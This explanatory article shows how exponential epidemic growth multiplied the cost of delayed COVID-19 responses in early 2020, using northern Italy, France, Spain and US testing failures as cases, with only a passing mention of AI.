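# Exponential growth and the cost of delayed response in early COVID-19, and whether AI carries the same penalty

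## How exponential spread turns days of delay into multiplied harm

COVID-19 is an infectious respiratory disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2. It was first noticed in Wuhan, China, in December 2019, and the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020. Nobody had a vaccine then and almost nobody was immune, so governments had to rely on non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs), which are measures other than drugs or vaccines that reduce transmission, such as closing venues or isolating cases. The most drastic was the lockdown, a legally enforced order to stay at home combined with the closure of most businesses. Countries took these steps on different dates, often after a week or more of hesitation, and much of the later argument about how well they responded is about how much harm the delay caused.

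Delay can do great harm because an unchecked epidemic grows exponentially. New infections multiply by the same factor over each equal period, so a late response leaves the outbreak larger at every later point. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect slow responses to AI to do similar harm, but that depends on whether the conditions that produce exponential growth in an epidemic also hold for AI.

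### Growth rate, doubling time and R

The doubling time is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. Epidemiologists also use the growth rate, r, which is roughly the proportional increase per day. The doubling time equals ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by r. In *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) estimated that the growth rate of confirmed UK cases in mid-March 2020 was about 0.24 per day, a doubling time of just under 3 days. Across Europe, they found an average doubling time of about 3 days before restrictions took hold, with countries ranging from 2.2 to 4.3. Most estimates in the early literature had been 5 to 7 days.

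Confirmed cases are an imperfect guide, since they also rise when laboratories test more people. Neil Ferguson, who led the COVID-19 modelling team at Imperial College London, makes this objection in his evidence to the UK's public inquiry, *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023). He thinks the 3-day doubling times are somewhat too short and derives 3.7 to 4.2 days from data on English hospital patients. Pellis and colleagues point out that under-reporting at a constant rate doesn't change the growth rate, and that Italian hospital and intensive care numbers, which depend less on testing policy, grew about as fast as Italian cases. A doubling time of three to four days seems a fair reading for western Europe that month.

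The more famous statistic is the reproduction number, R, the average number of people one infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. To stop growth, a government has to block half of transmission if R is 2 and three-quarters if R is 4. But R does not measure how fast an epidemic spreads. Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022) note in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* that an epidemic with an R of 2 doubles in each generation of infections. A generation could last two days or two weeks.

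The length of a generation, called the generation interval, is the time from one person's infection to the infection of someone they pass the virus to. Challen, Brooks-Pollock and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of the severe acute respiratory syndrome coronavirus 2 serial intervals*, estimated a mean of 4.9 days. The interval is hard to observe, and it changes with behaviour. It shortens when people isolate once they feel ill, because they have less chance to infect others late in their infection. Sender, Bar-On and colleagues (2022), in *The unmitigated profile of COVID-19 infectiousness*, estimated a mean of 9.7 days from 77 pairs of linked cases in China before mid-January 2020, when few people were taking precautions.

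Suppose everyone who catches the virus passes it on exactly T days later. Infections then multiply by R every T days, so R = e^(rT). With r at 0.24 and T at 4.9 days, R is about 3.2. Real intervals vary, and in a growing epidemic the quick transmissions contribute more to growth, so a somewhat lower R produces the same growth rate. For intervals that follow a gamma distribution (a common bell-like curve with a longer right tail), Parag and colleagues give r = b(R^(1/a) − 1), where a and b are the shape and rate of the curve. With the mean and spread that Challen and colleagues estimated, R is about 2.9. The simplest epidemic model, which sorts people into susceptible, infectious and recovered, has r = (R − 1)/T and gives an R of 2.2.

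So one observed growth rate can fit quite different values of R. Pellis and colleagues found a range from 2 to 5 for growth of 0.25 per day, depending mostly on how much transmission they assumed happened before symptoms. One value of R can also fit different growth rates. An early estimate of R = 2.2 came from a doubling time of 7.4 days, but 2.2 also fits an epidemic that doubles every 3.5 days. Governments can use R to judge how hard to act, but the doubling time is better for judging how soon, and anyone can read it off a chart of cases.

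### The delay factor

Let I be the number of new infections per day when a measure takes effect. If the measure takes effect d days later, and daily infections double every D days in the meantime, that number becomes I × 2^(d/D), where 2^(d/D) is the delay factor.

It applies to the whole wave as well as to that one day. Under steady exponential growth, all the infections up to the turning point add up to I × D/ln 2. If new infections then halve every H days, the infections still to come add up to I × H/ln 2. Both sums are proportional to I, so tripling I triples the wave, and it triples the deaths too if the share of infected people who die stays the same. (When hospitals fill up, that share may rise.)

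| Doubling time | Delay factor for 7 days | Share of the wave avoided by acting 7 days sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5.0 | 80% |
| 4 days | 3.4 | 70% |
| 5 days | 2.6 | 62% |
| 7 days | 2.0 | 50% |

Because the doubling time is in the exponent, a modest error in estimating it produces a large error in the estimated effect of waiting. A planner who believed cases doubled every 7 days would expect a two-week delay to make the wave 4 times larger. If cases actually doubled every 3 days, the wave would be about 25 times larger.

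The derivation assumes suppression, meaning measures strong enough to bring R below 1. Mitigation slows the epidemic, which then ends only when enough people are immune. Under mitigation, delay changes the height and date of the peak more than the final count.

Suppression also works more slowly than the growth it reverses. If infections double every 4 days and halve every 14 days under restrictions, a week of delay adds 7/4 = 1.75 doublings. Returning infections to their level before the delay then takes 1.75 halvings, or 24.5 days of restrictions, which is 3.5 days for each day of delay.

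A strict lockdown can halve infections faster than the 14 days used here as an illustration. Ferguson gives an R of 0.6 to 0.7 for England's first lockdown, which corresponds to halving every 7 to 10 days if the mean generation interval was 4.9 days. At that rate, recovering the same lost week would take 12 to 17 days. For infections to fall as fast as they had risen, R would have had to drop from about 2.2 to 0.4, which means blocking more than four-fifths of all transmission. That is very hard when people still live together and some still have to go to work.

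Ferguson also points out that a government that acts earlier can use weaker measures and still have the same number of deaths. In the example above, if restrictions began a week sooner, infections could halve only every 56 days or so and the wave would still be the same total size. R could then be roughly 0.94 instead of 0.78. The milder restrictions would have to last much longer, though, so whether they are better depends on how much harm each day of them does.

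### From infection to death

None of this growth is visible on the day it happens. Symptoms start about 5 days after infection on average, and a test result comes later. In the UK from mid-March 2020, most people could get a test only once they were in hospital. In *Understanding an evolving pandemic*, Ward and Johnsen (2021) calculated the later delays from UK patient records. In the first wave, the mean time from infection to hospital was 8 days, from hospital to death about 10, and from infection to death just under 20. Across the later phases up to January 2021, the mean time from infection to death ranged from 17 to 25 days.

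Planners in early 2020 had much less evidence, but it supported the same conclusion. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, lists three early studies of 24 to 41 patients each, which put the average time from first symptoms to death at 18 to 20 days. The time between some steps also changed during the epidemic. *Ten months of temporal variation in the clinical journey of hospitalised patients* gives a median of 5 days from symptoms to hospital admission overall, but 9 days for people who fell ill at the very start of March 2020.

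Individual times vary widely around these averages. Some people die within a week or so of infection, so each day's deaths include some from recent, much larger groups of infections. With 4-day doubling and the spread that Ward and Johnsen fitted, the deaths on any day reflect an epidemic roughly 11 times smaller than the current one. If every fatal infection took exactly 20 days, it would be about 30 times smaller. Ferguson and a colleague used a similar rule of thumb in March 2020. If 1% of infections are fatal, each death implies about 100 infections some two weeks earlier. They assumed the epidemic had grown tenfold since then, so one death meant something like 1,000 infections.

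The same arithmetic explains why deaths keep climbing after transmission has fallen. When restrictions begin, about nine in ten of the deaths that existing infections will cause have yet to happen, and a stay-at-home order cannot prevent them. Infected people also keep infecting others in their household for a while. Bradde, Cerruti and Bouchaud (2020), in *Did lockdowns serve their purpose?*, aligned European death curves by lockdown date and found that daily deaths peaked about 20 days after lockdown, regardless of when it began. They take this as strong evidence that lockdowns worked. The pattern is consistent with that, but the peak in deaths is too blurred to date the peak in infections to within a few days, and other changes in behaviour clustered around the same dates.

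Governments therefore had to act without knowing whether their last measure had been enough. Pellis and colleagues found that after the UK told people with symptoms to isolate at home from 13 March 2020, confirmed cases kept growing at the same rate for about nine days and rose roughly eightfold. Italian cases did much the same after schools closed nationally on 5 March. If a government waits to see the effect of one measure before adding another, cases double three times during each wait. At that rate, doubling the number of hospital beds delays a shortage by three days.

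Faster data can shorten the delay. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* describes a simulated outbreak in which restrictions tighten or ease automatically with the case count. When the counts came from rapid public testing and were 2 days old, total infections were 80% lower than when they came from hospitals and were 14 days old, and restrictions were slightly lighter on average. The simulated policymaker follows the rule more reliably than real ones usually do, so the 80% is best read as a sign of how much lag can matter. Real testing systems sometimes added delays, as in the United States in February 2020. Contact tracers and hospitals also have fixed capacities, which a fast-growing outbreak can exceed before the next case count arrives.

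### Where the formula stops working

The delay factor is exact only if infections keep growing at their original rate throughout the delay. Otherwise, the multiplier depends on the actual growth on each day. Immunity is one factor that lowers this growth, because each infection leaves one fewer person for the virus to infect, and R falls in proportion. This effect was small in spring 2020. Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, put immunity in Britain after the first wave at only 5 to 10%. A fivefold multiplier would be impossible in an epidemic that had already reached a third of the population.

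Voluntary distancing is a larger complication, since many people cut their contacts before the law requires it. Ferguson's team left such changes out of the projections it gave the government in mid-March 2020 because it had no validated model of them. Wood later used UK deaths to estimate when the fatal infections occurred, and concluded that these infections were already falling before the lockdown of 24 March. Many different infection curves can produce the same deaths, and Wood chose among them by requiring a smooth one, so the exact turning point is debatable. If caution and milder measures had stretched the doubling time from 4 days to 7 during the week in dispute, the delay factor for that week would drop from 3.4 to 2.0. If infections were already falling, the week would have added no growth. Timing could still have mattered, because some of the early decline may have come from official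 advice and closures short of lockdown, which could also have started sooner.

A successful early response also leaves more people susceptible to a second wave once restrictions end, because they escaped infection in the first. Rice and colleagues reran the Imperial team's simulation of the UK, with most measures lasting three months, and counted deaths over the whole epidemic. Adding school and university closures to home isolation, household quarantine and distancing for the over-70s shrank the first wave but raised total deaths. The virus came back among the young after the closures ended, and it was still circulating when older people stopped distancing. This result depends heavily on two assumptions that proved false: that no vaccine would ever arrive, and that nobody would reimpose restrictions when infections returned. When a vaccine is on the way, delaying an infection has a good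 chance of preventing it.

A later model that follows actual events through 2022 suggests the effect can be real but is usually outweighed. *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics* compares what happened in 74 countries with a scenario in which schools stayed open. The closures lowered peak pressure on hospitals in 72 of them. The estimated effect on total deaths varied widely. Thailand had 73% fewer deaths than it would have had with open schools, while the United Kingdom had 7% more.

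For these reasons, deaths in one wave and deaths over the whole pandemic should be considered separately. Ferguson notes that more than two-thirds of the UK's COVID-19 deaths reported before April 2021 came after 1 September 2020. Even if acting a week sooner in March had prevented 70% of the deaths before September and left the later waves unchanged, the total to April 2021 would have fallen by less than a quarter. The end date affects the estimated reduction even within 2020. When Ferguson's team modelled an English lockdown one week earlier, deaths to the end of November fell by 48%. They would have fallen further if the smaller spring wave in the model had not let the autumn wave grow slightly faster.

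## Northern Italy, February and March 2020: a warning other governments could see

Italy was the first European country to suffer a large local outbreak. It imposed a national lockdown 18 days after confirming its first local case. Other European governments watched this happen while their own epidemics were about a week or more behind.

On the night of 20 February, doctors in Codogno, a town of 16,000 people south-east of Milan, confirmed that a 38-year-old man with pneumonia had COVID-19. He had not been to China and knew nobody who had the virus. By the following day there were 28 known cases in the area. The government then quarantined 11 municipalities, called red zones, with a total of more than 50,000 residents. Ten were in Lombardy and one, Vo', was in neighbouring Veneto. A week later, according to *Approaches to Daily Monitoring of the SARS-CoV-2 Outbreak in Northern Italy*, the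 country had 650 cases.

### A month of unseen spread

Most of that rise came from detecting an epidemic that was already under way. *The early phase of the COVID-19 outbreak in Lombardy, Italy* (Cereda, Tirani and colleagues, 2020) analysed the region's first 5,830 confirmed cases, up to 8 March. Several of the researchers worked for the regional health authority, whose staff had interviewed patients and their contacts. Ordering the cases by the day symptoms began, instead of the day a laboratory reported them, showed that 388 people had fallen ill before 20 February, some of them in January. By the time doctors diagnosed the man in Codogno, the virus had reached most municipalities in southern Lombardy.

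The estimated R for the region was 3.1 before measures took hold. Infections doubled every 2.6 days in Lombardy as a whole, every 3.1 days around Bergamo and every 3.5 days around Codogno. The regional figure is probably the shortest because it also includes the virus's spread to new places. On average, 7.3 days passed between a patient's first symptoms and the case appearing in the region's database. At the regional growth rate that is nearly three doublings, so the database showed officials an epidemic about a seventh of its real size, even before accounting for untested people.

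Doctors had missed the early cases largely because a patient counted as a suspected case only with a link to China, to a known case or to a hospital treating such cases. On 7 February Italy's national health institute reported that the virus was not circulating in the country, and on 18 February a senior health ministry official hoped it might all be over by 28 March. Both statements come from a chronology that judges at the Tribunale di Brescia (2023) compiled when deciding whether anyone had committed a crime.

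Cereda and colleagues credit the red zone around Codogno with a critical role in controlling the outbreak there. Their counts of confirmed cases by province give some support to this:

| Province | Fell ill by 19 February | Fell ill 20–25 February | Fell ill from 26 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lodi (includes Codogno) | 132 | 258 | 212 |
| Bergamo | 91 | 307 | 462 |
| Brescia | 38 | 120 | 396 |

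The last column is incomplete because of reporting delays, and the region stopped testing people without symptoms on 26 February. Both problems affected all three provinces, but only Lodi's numbers fell. However, the estimated R also began to decline around 20 February in Bergamo and Cremona, which had no red zone. People were probably already becoming more careful, and schools had closed and public events had stopped across the region.

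### Testing a whole town

Vo' gives cleaner evidence, because researchers tested most of its 3,275 residents. A resident died on 21 February, the first known COVID-19 death in Italy, and the regional authorities locked the town down for 14 days. *Suppression of a SARS-CoV-2 outbreak in the Italian municipality of Vo’* (Lavezzo, Franchin and colleagues, 2020) reports two swab surveys, one of 2,812 people around the start of the lockdown and one of 2,343 at the end. The first found 73 infections (2.6%). The second found 29 (1.2%), of which 8 were new. Across both surveys, 42.5% of infected people had no symptoms when tested and developed none later.

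From the chains of transmission, the researchers estimated that R fell from 2.49 (range 1.31 to 4.00) before the lockdown to 0.41 (0.21 to 0.63) after it. The uncertainty is wide, but the entire later range is below 1. In their model, about 5% of the town caught the virus, compared with 86% if nobody had done anything. A later antibody survey, *SARS-CoV-2 antibody dynamics and transmission from community-wide serological testing*, estimated that 3.5% had been infected by May, so the model's figure was slightly high but of the right order of magnitude.

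Vo' both confined its residents and isolated those who tested positive, so the drop in R was the combined effect of the two measures. The town was also small and detected its outbreak about three weeks after the virus arrived. Still, it showed that a European community could bring R far below 1 within two weeks. By the time Lavezzo and colleagues published these results, the first wave in Europe was over.

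### Alzano and Nembro

Alzano Lombardo and Nembro are neighbouring towns with about 25,000 residents between them, in the Val Seriana, a valley north-east of Bergamo. Cases there rose quickly in the last week of February, and the hospital in Alzano had an outbreak, but no authority closed the towns.

On 22 February the government's scientific committee recommended isolating areas with active transmission, provided it was done promptly. At its meetings between 26 February and 1 March, the committee did not propose extending the red zone to the valley. Attilio Fontana, the president of Lombardy, wrote to the national government on 27 and 28 February asking it to keep existing measures broadly unchanged for another week. On 2 March the committee told the prime minister, Giuseppe Conte, that the two towns needed restrictions on entry and exit, and the region backed a closure the next day. Security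 forces were ready to seal the area, according to The Local's *Italy’s ex-PM and health minister cleared in Covid investigation* (2023). On 8 March the government instead restricted movement across all of Lombardy. It extended the restrictions to the rest of Italy on 9 March and closed restaurants and most shops on 11 March.

Afterwards, Lombardy's officials said the decision had been up to the national government, while officials in Rome said the regions could have ordered their own lockdowns (Michigan Public, 2020). The emergency decree of 23 February gave some support to both positions, because it gave the power to order such measures mainly to the prime minister but let local authorities act in cases of extreme urgency. Fontana and the health minister, Roberto Speranza, had acted together within a day around Codogno.

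### How many deaths an earlier closure would have prevented

Prosecutors in Bergamo asked Andrea Crisanti, a microbiologist and one of the leaders of the Vo' study, to assess the effects of the delay. According to Capocci's *The Bergamo Covid inquiry finds deadly mix of poor planning*, Crisanti's report also covered the Alzano hospital and the unused national pandemic plan. To estimate the effect of an earlier closure, Crisanti modelled the epidemic with a red zone in the Val Seriana and compared the result with the province's recorded excess deaths (deaths above the normal number for the time of year). He estimated that a red zone starting on 27 February would have prevented 4,148 deaths in Bergamo province, and one starting on 3 March would have prevented 2,659.

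The province had about 6,000 excess deaths in the first wave, so the larger number is 69% of them. The delay factor gives a rough check on that estimate. Lombardy's restrictions came 10 days after 27 February, and if infections had doubled every 3.1 days throughout, stopping growth across the province on the earlier date would have avoided 89% of the wave. Crisanti's figures for his two dates imply slower growth. The deaths that would still have occurred rise from about 1,850 to 3,340 over five days, a doubling time of around six days. His estimate is therefore well within the range that exponential growth could produce.

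It is harder to accept that closing one valley could have prevented 4,148 deaths. Only 163 of those deaths were in Alzano and Nembro. Preventing nearly all the rest depends on the closure protecting other places, and the virus was already in many of them. In Cereda and colleagues' data, 398 people in Bergamo province had symptoms by 25 February, counting only patients whom laboratories later confirmed and whose records gave both a province and a date. Infections already in the city of Bergamo would have kept multiplying outside the cordon.

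The model's result also depends on the closure working well. *Only strict quarantine measures can curb the coronavirus disease (COVID-19) outbreak* (Sjödin, Wilder-Smith and colleagues, 2020) simulated a locked-down Italian town and found that the outbreak could be curbed only if residents kept to their homes very strictly and households were small. Vo' curbed its outbreak with the help of mass testing, which Lombardy did not have the capacity to repeat for a whole valley. A red zone on 27 February would very likely have saved lives, partly by alerting everyone else in the province. But 4,148 is better treated as the benefit of an early closure that worked almost everywhere, a more generous assumption than a cordon around a few towns.

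### How the criminal cases ended

The prosecutors accused Conte, Speranza, Fontana and a number of officials and scientific advisers of negligently causing an epidemic and of the manslaughter of 57 named people. On 7 June 2023, the special panel of judges in Brescia that handles alleged crimes by ministers dropped the case against Conte and Speranza. The judges said nothing in the files showed that the 57 were among the 4,148 who would have lived, ANSA (2023) reported. A manslaughter charge needs a particular victim, but a model can estimate how many people a decision killed without identifying any of them. The judges also found no sign that Conte knew about the two towns before 2 March, and thought it unreasonable to expect a closure that day, according to ANSA's *Immediate red zone extension wd have been unreasonable* (2023).

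The same panel dismissed the epidemic charges against Fontana and the others on 24 July 2023, at the request of prosecutors in Brescia. It held that a person commits the crime of causing an epidemic by actively spreading germs, so nobody can commit it by failing to act. The joint sections of Italy's highest criminal court (Corte di cassazione, 2025) have since ruled, in an unrelated case from Sardinia, that an omission can be enough. That removes one of the legal grounds for the dismissals, but linking a late closure to an individual death remains difficult.

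Ranieri Guerra, a former senior World Health Organization official, and two former health ministry officials faced a separate case over the failure to update the national pandemic plan, which dated from 2006. A judge in Rome ended the case on 12 May 2026 because too much time had passed, Secolo d'Italia's *Covid, l'ultima beffa* (2026) reported. Maria Cristina Rota, who led the Bergamo investigation, still thought in November 2026 that the charge of negligent epidemic had been sound. "We wanted to give answers to the people of Bergamo," she said in an interview summarised in Zazoom's *L'inchiesta sul Covid?* (2026). No court has tried anyone for the decision on Alzano and Nembro, so rival experts have not challenged Crisanti's number at a trial.

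### What other governments could see

People outside Italy could see what was happening in Lombardy's hospitals without a reconstruction of the Val Seriana outbreak. In the first days of March, three of the region's senior intensive care doctors, Maurizio Cecconi, Antonio Pesenti and Giacomo Grasselli, wrote to colleagues across Europe through the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine. They warned that about a tenth of the patients testing positive needed intensive care and that hospitals elsewhere should prepare at once.

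On 13 March the same three doctors published a forecast in the medical journal *JAMA*. Lombardy had about 720 intensive care beds before the outbreak, and in winter 85 to 90% of them were normally full. By 7 March its units had admitted 556 patients with the virus. The total would reach about 869 by 20 March if admissions kept rising in a straight line, or about 14,500 if they kept rising exponentially. The actual total was around 1,600 by 18 March, far below the exponential forecast but almost double the linear one. Restrictions and public caution had begun to slow the epidemic, and the number of beds also limited admissions. The hospitals coped as far as they did by converting operating theatres and wards, and in early April they had nearly 1,400 patients in intensive care at once.

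Also in mid-March, Giuseppe and Andrea Remuzzi similarly forecast in *The Lancet* that intensive care units across Italy would be full within about a week if growth continued. These articles came too late to influence what France and Spain did at the start of the month. But the doctors' letter came early enough, and so did the news of Italy's total death toll, which rose from 34 on 1 March to 463 on 9 March, doubling about every two days.

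### France and Spain in early March

France allowed about 3,000 Juventus supporters to travel from Turin to a football match in Lyon on 26 February. On 6 March President Emmanuel Macron went to the theatre in Paris to encourage people to keep going out. The government banned gatherings of more than 1,000 people on 8 March, and on 12 March Macron announced that schools would close. He nevertheless went ahead with the first round of local elections on 15 March. From midday on 17 March, anyone leaving home had to carry a signed form giving a permitted reason.

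Spain changed course even faster. On 8 March about 120,000 people marched through Madrid for International Women's Day, and the Vox party held an indoor rally for thousands of its supporters. The next day the regional government announced that Madrid's schools would close. On 14 March the national government confined the whole population to their homes. A Madrid judge later investigated the official who had allowed the march, and closed the case in June 2020. Many more people were mixing in trains, offices and bars that Sunday and the days around it, so Spain's epidemic can't be blamed on one event. But the march is evidence of what the authorities still thought was safe. With a doubling time of 3 days, infections would have quadrupled in the six days between the march and the national lockdown.

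France and Spain had about a week's warning from Italy, but they locked down at most a few days earlier in their epidemics than Italy had. Palladino, Bollon and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Implementation of the Lockdown on the Number of COVID-19 Deaths*, aligned national epidemics by the day each country reached 50 confirmed cases. France reached that point 6 days after Italy and locked down 8 days after it, while Spain reached it 7 days after Italy and locked down 5 days after. By this measure, France acted two days later in its epidemic than Italy had, and Spain two days earlier. Measured by deaths, both countries acted earlier than Italy. Italy had reported 463 deaths when it locked down, while France and Spain had each reported fewer than 200, a difference of roughly four days if deaths doubled every 3 days.

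Palladino and colleagues also estimated how many deaths much earlier lockdowns would have prevented. They fitted a growth trend to each country's daily deaths, let the trend change 18 days after lockdown, and then moved that change earlier to match Hubei, the Chinese province around Wuhan, which locked down 3 days after its 50th case. Estimated deaths up to 15 August were 81% lower in Italy, 92% lower in France and 78% lower in Spain. They attributed the entire change in trend to lockdown, including any effect of voluntary precautions, and assumed that nothing would have gone wrong after reopening. To match Hubei's timing, Italy would have had to confine 60 million people on 25 February, four days after learning that it had an outbreak.

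### Why the warning had so little effect

Pellis and colleagues found similar doubling times across Europe before restrictions, although many people believed Italy was a special case. Italy's population is old, and many grandparents see their families often, which can raise the number of deaths but does little to explain how fast the virus spread. Lombardy's health system was not unusually weak either. In the standard pre-pandemic comparison, Italy had 12.5 intensive care beds per 100,000 people, against 11.6 in France and 9.7 in Spain, so French and Spanish ministers had little reason to feel safer on that measure.

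Another explanation is that governments misjudged how much time they had. A country has to estimate its lag behind Italy from known cases, so if it detects a smaller share of its infections than Italy does, it will seem further behind than it is. The British government said on 12 March that the UK was about four weeks behind, but the 50-case dates from Palladino and colleagues suggest ten days. Each extra 3 days of imagined lag halves the apparent size of the local epidemic. This explanation fits Britain better than France, which was so close behind Italy on any count that nobody could have expected to have another month.

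A third possibility is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how quickly a quantity will grow when it multiplies by a constant factor. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index of pollution that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to guess its value five years later. Continuing the pattern gives about 22,000. In tasks like this, it was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Participants did no better if the experimenters first explained exponential growth to them, or if they dealt with growth processes in their daily lives.

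Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast looked for the same bias in how people understood the pandemic, in three studies of Americans in late March 2020. Participants tended to see the growth in cases as a straight line, conservatives more than liberals. People who were told about the bias and how to avoid it gave higher forecasts and supported social distancing more. This is more encouraging than the 1975 result, though it is easier to give a higher number in a survey than to close a business.

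These experiments tested members of the public, whereas governments had advisers who could do the calculation. The bias probably affected governments' decisions more by shaping what ministers thought voters would accept. France's decision to go ahead with its elections is hard to attribute to misperception. On 12 March, Macron told the country that this was its gravest health crisis in a century and closed the schools, but he still let the vote take place three days later. Opposition leaders had pressed him not to postpone it.

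Some of the evidence that now makes the choice look easy came later. In early March nobody knew that around two in five infections might cause no symptoms, and Italy's advisers still thought it unjustified to test people who felt well. More importantly, no European country had yet seen a national lockdown work. Italy's daily deaths did not peak until late March, so a government that copied Italy in the first half of the month had to accept enormous disruption based on figures from China and a few small towns. That is a fair defence of hesitating over a full lockdown, but a much weaker one of encouraging people to go to the theatre, or of allowing a march of 120,000 people, in a week when Italy's death toll was doubling every two days.

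## The United States, January to March 2020: testing that trailed the virus

The United States confirmed its first case on 20 January 2020, a month before doctors in Codogno found theirs. The patient had just returned from Wuhan to Washington State. By then the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, already had a test that worked in its own laboratories. But for most of February, hardly any other laboratory could run the test, and doctors could get it only for patients who met narrow criteria. Few tests therefore came back positive, and officials saw little to respond to.

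### A kit that failed in most laboratories

China published the virus's genome on 10 January, and the CDC developed its test within a week, according to its *Initial Public Health Response and Interim Clinical Guidance*. State and local public health laboratories needed the test as a kit, and the CDC assigned a research laboratory with two or three scientists to make it. *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure*, a 2023 audit by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) Office of Inspector General, describes what happened next.

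The lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. The CDC had no sample of the virus yet, so it needed artificial viral material to check the kits. Outside manufacturers couldn't supply any for at least two weeks, so a CDC facility made its own, in the same space where it made the kits' reagents, the chemicals that detect the virus. The facility normally kept these jobs apart because stray viral material in the reagents can produce false positives. Staff also worked from about four versions of the quality control procedures, and the CDC shipped the kits before it had finished checking them.

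The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, authorised the kit on 4 February, and the CDC sent it to more than 100 laboratories. On 10 February the CDC told the FDA that ten of them were having trouble with one component. Two days later the number had risen to 26. By 21 February only seven public health laboratories were using the test. CDC scientists eventually traced the failure to contamination during manufacturing and a possible design flaw (Lee, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021, *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*).

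The component that caused most of the trouble was not essential. The CDC had included it to detect related coronaviruses in case the new one mutated. On 26 February, once CDC data showed that the test worked as well without it, the FDA let laboratories leave it out. That was 16 days after the first reports of trouble. An epidemic that doubles every 3.4 days, the central estimate for Washington State, grows about 26-fold in 16 days.

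### Why other laboratories did not fill the gap

No other test had FDA authorisation until 29 February. In a declared health emergency, the FDA can authorise a test on lighter evidence than usual, but the developer still has to apply. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) found that many laboratories didn't know they could apply. Applicants also had to show that their tests worked on patient samples, which were scarce. In the Inspector General's survey, 173 of the 226 developers who had tried to get suitable material said this was at least somewhat difficult.

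The FDA was slow to notice the gap because it dealt with test developers and had little contact with the laboratories that used the tests. It assumed that dozens of laboratories were running the CDC's kit, and learned otherwise from news reports. When the FDA asked the CDC for the number on 21 February, the CDC said seven, but added that these sites and its own laboratories were meeting the nation's needs. Three days later, the Association of Public Health Laboratories asked the FDA to let some of its members use their own tests.

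On 29 February the FDA allowed qualified laboratories to start testing and apply for authorization afterwards, within 15 working days. Seven had done so a week later, and 65 by late March. The CDC's contractors also released more than a million tests in the first week of March.

The FDA's original caution had a reason, as some unreliable tests reached the market after it relaxed its rules. The agency took only a day to authorise the CDC's kit once the application was complete, so slow reviewing explains little of the lost time. The bigger weakness was that the federal government relied on a single supplier and had no plan in case that supplier's test failed.

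### Who could get a test

Even with a working kit, the CDC's criteria would have kept most cases from being tested. *Demographic, clinical, and epidemiologic characteristics of persons under investigation* (McGovern, Stenger and colleagues, 2021) lists the changes to those criteria. To qualify in January, a patient had to have a fever, symptoms of a lower respiratory illness, and either recent travel from Wuhan or close contact with a confirmed or suspected case. In February the CDC added travellers from the rest of mainland China, but only if they needed hospital care. On 12 February it added a footnote covering patients with severe, unexplained respiratory illness and no known exposure. On 28 February it moved that rule into the main criteria and extended the list of affected places beyond China. By 29 February the list included Iran, Italy, Japan and South Korea.

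Between 17 January and 29 February the CDC took 2,192 calls about possible cases, and health workers collected samples from 711 people, about 16 a day nationwide. McGovern and colleagues could match results to 544 of them, and 36 were positive. Up to 12 February, 13 of the 15 positive patients had travelled from China. After that date, 12 of the 21 had no known exposure. The early results made the virus seem confined to travellers and their contacts, but the CDC was testing hardly anyone else. On 21 February the CDC thought it had enough testing capacity, perhaps because few patients qualified for a test and demand was therefore low.

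Routine monitoring of respiratory illness didn't detect the spread either, because it was flu season. According to the CDC's *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19*, these systems showed nothing unusual even around Seattle in the early weeks of rapid spread.

### Dating the outbreak in Washington State

The Seattle Flu Study was already collecting swabs from people with respiratory illnesses, which gave Seattle one source of evidence that did not depend on the CDC's criteria. On 28 February health officials identified a case in Snohomish County, north of the city, in someone who had not travelled. Researchers sequenced the virus and found it closely resembled the one from the first American patient, who lived in the same county. They suggested publicly on 29 February that it might have been spreading there since mid-January.

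Bedford, Greninger and colleagues later analysed 455 genomes collected in Washington state up to 15 March (*Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state*, 2020). The virus gains about two mutations a month, so the differences between genomes indicate when their common ancestor existed and how fast the outbreak grew. Of the genomes, 84% belonged to a single cluster, whose common ancestor dated from about 2 February (95% interval 22 January to 10 February). The cluster doubled every 3.4 days (2.6 to 4.6). The team also tested 10,382 stored swabs. All 5,270 from before 21 February were negative, while 65 of the 5,112 collected from then on were positive. The team estimated prevalence on 1 March at very roughly one person in 2,000.

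The first patient may not have been the source of this cluster. Worobey, Pekar and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence of SARS-CoV-2 in Europe and North America*, simulated 1,000 outbreaks starting from that patient's virus on 15 January and drew a sample of genomes from each. None produced the pattern in the real family tree, where the cluster was two mutations away from the first patient's virus with no other branches in between. A larger set of real genomes did contain one such branch, but only about 1% of simulations had so few. The researchers dated a separate introduction to around 1 February (14 January to 15 February), using air travel and case data to account for unsampled viruses.

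The two papers appeared on the same day and give mostly the same dates. Bedford and colleagues also accepted that a separate introduction was possible. But the revision matters for judging the early response, because it suggests that contact tracers had contained the first case. It also implies a smaller outbreak, because at the simulations' median doubling time of 4.7 days, an outbreak that starts 17 days later is about 12 times smaller on any given date. Even with the later start, the virus had spread undetected for about four weeks.

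### From reported cases to infections

Two modelling studies estimated how many infections the whole country had missed. Perkins, Cavany and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating unobserved SARS-CoV-2 infections in the United States*, simulated chains of infection from imported cases and fitted the results to the 39 deaths from local transmission reported by 12 March. Their median estimate was 108,689 local infections by that date, compared with 1,514 reported cases. The 95% interval runs from 1,023 to 14.2 million, mainly because R could have been anywhere from 1.6 to 3.9. The top of that range is implausible in hindsight, since it would have meant more than 100,000 deaths within weeks. It is much safer to conclude that infections outnumbered reported cases many times over, since they exceeded 10,000 in 82.5% of the simulations.

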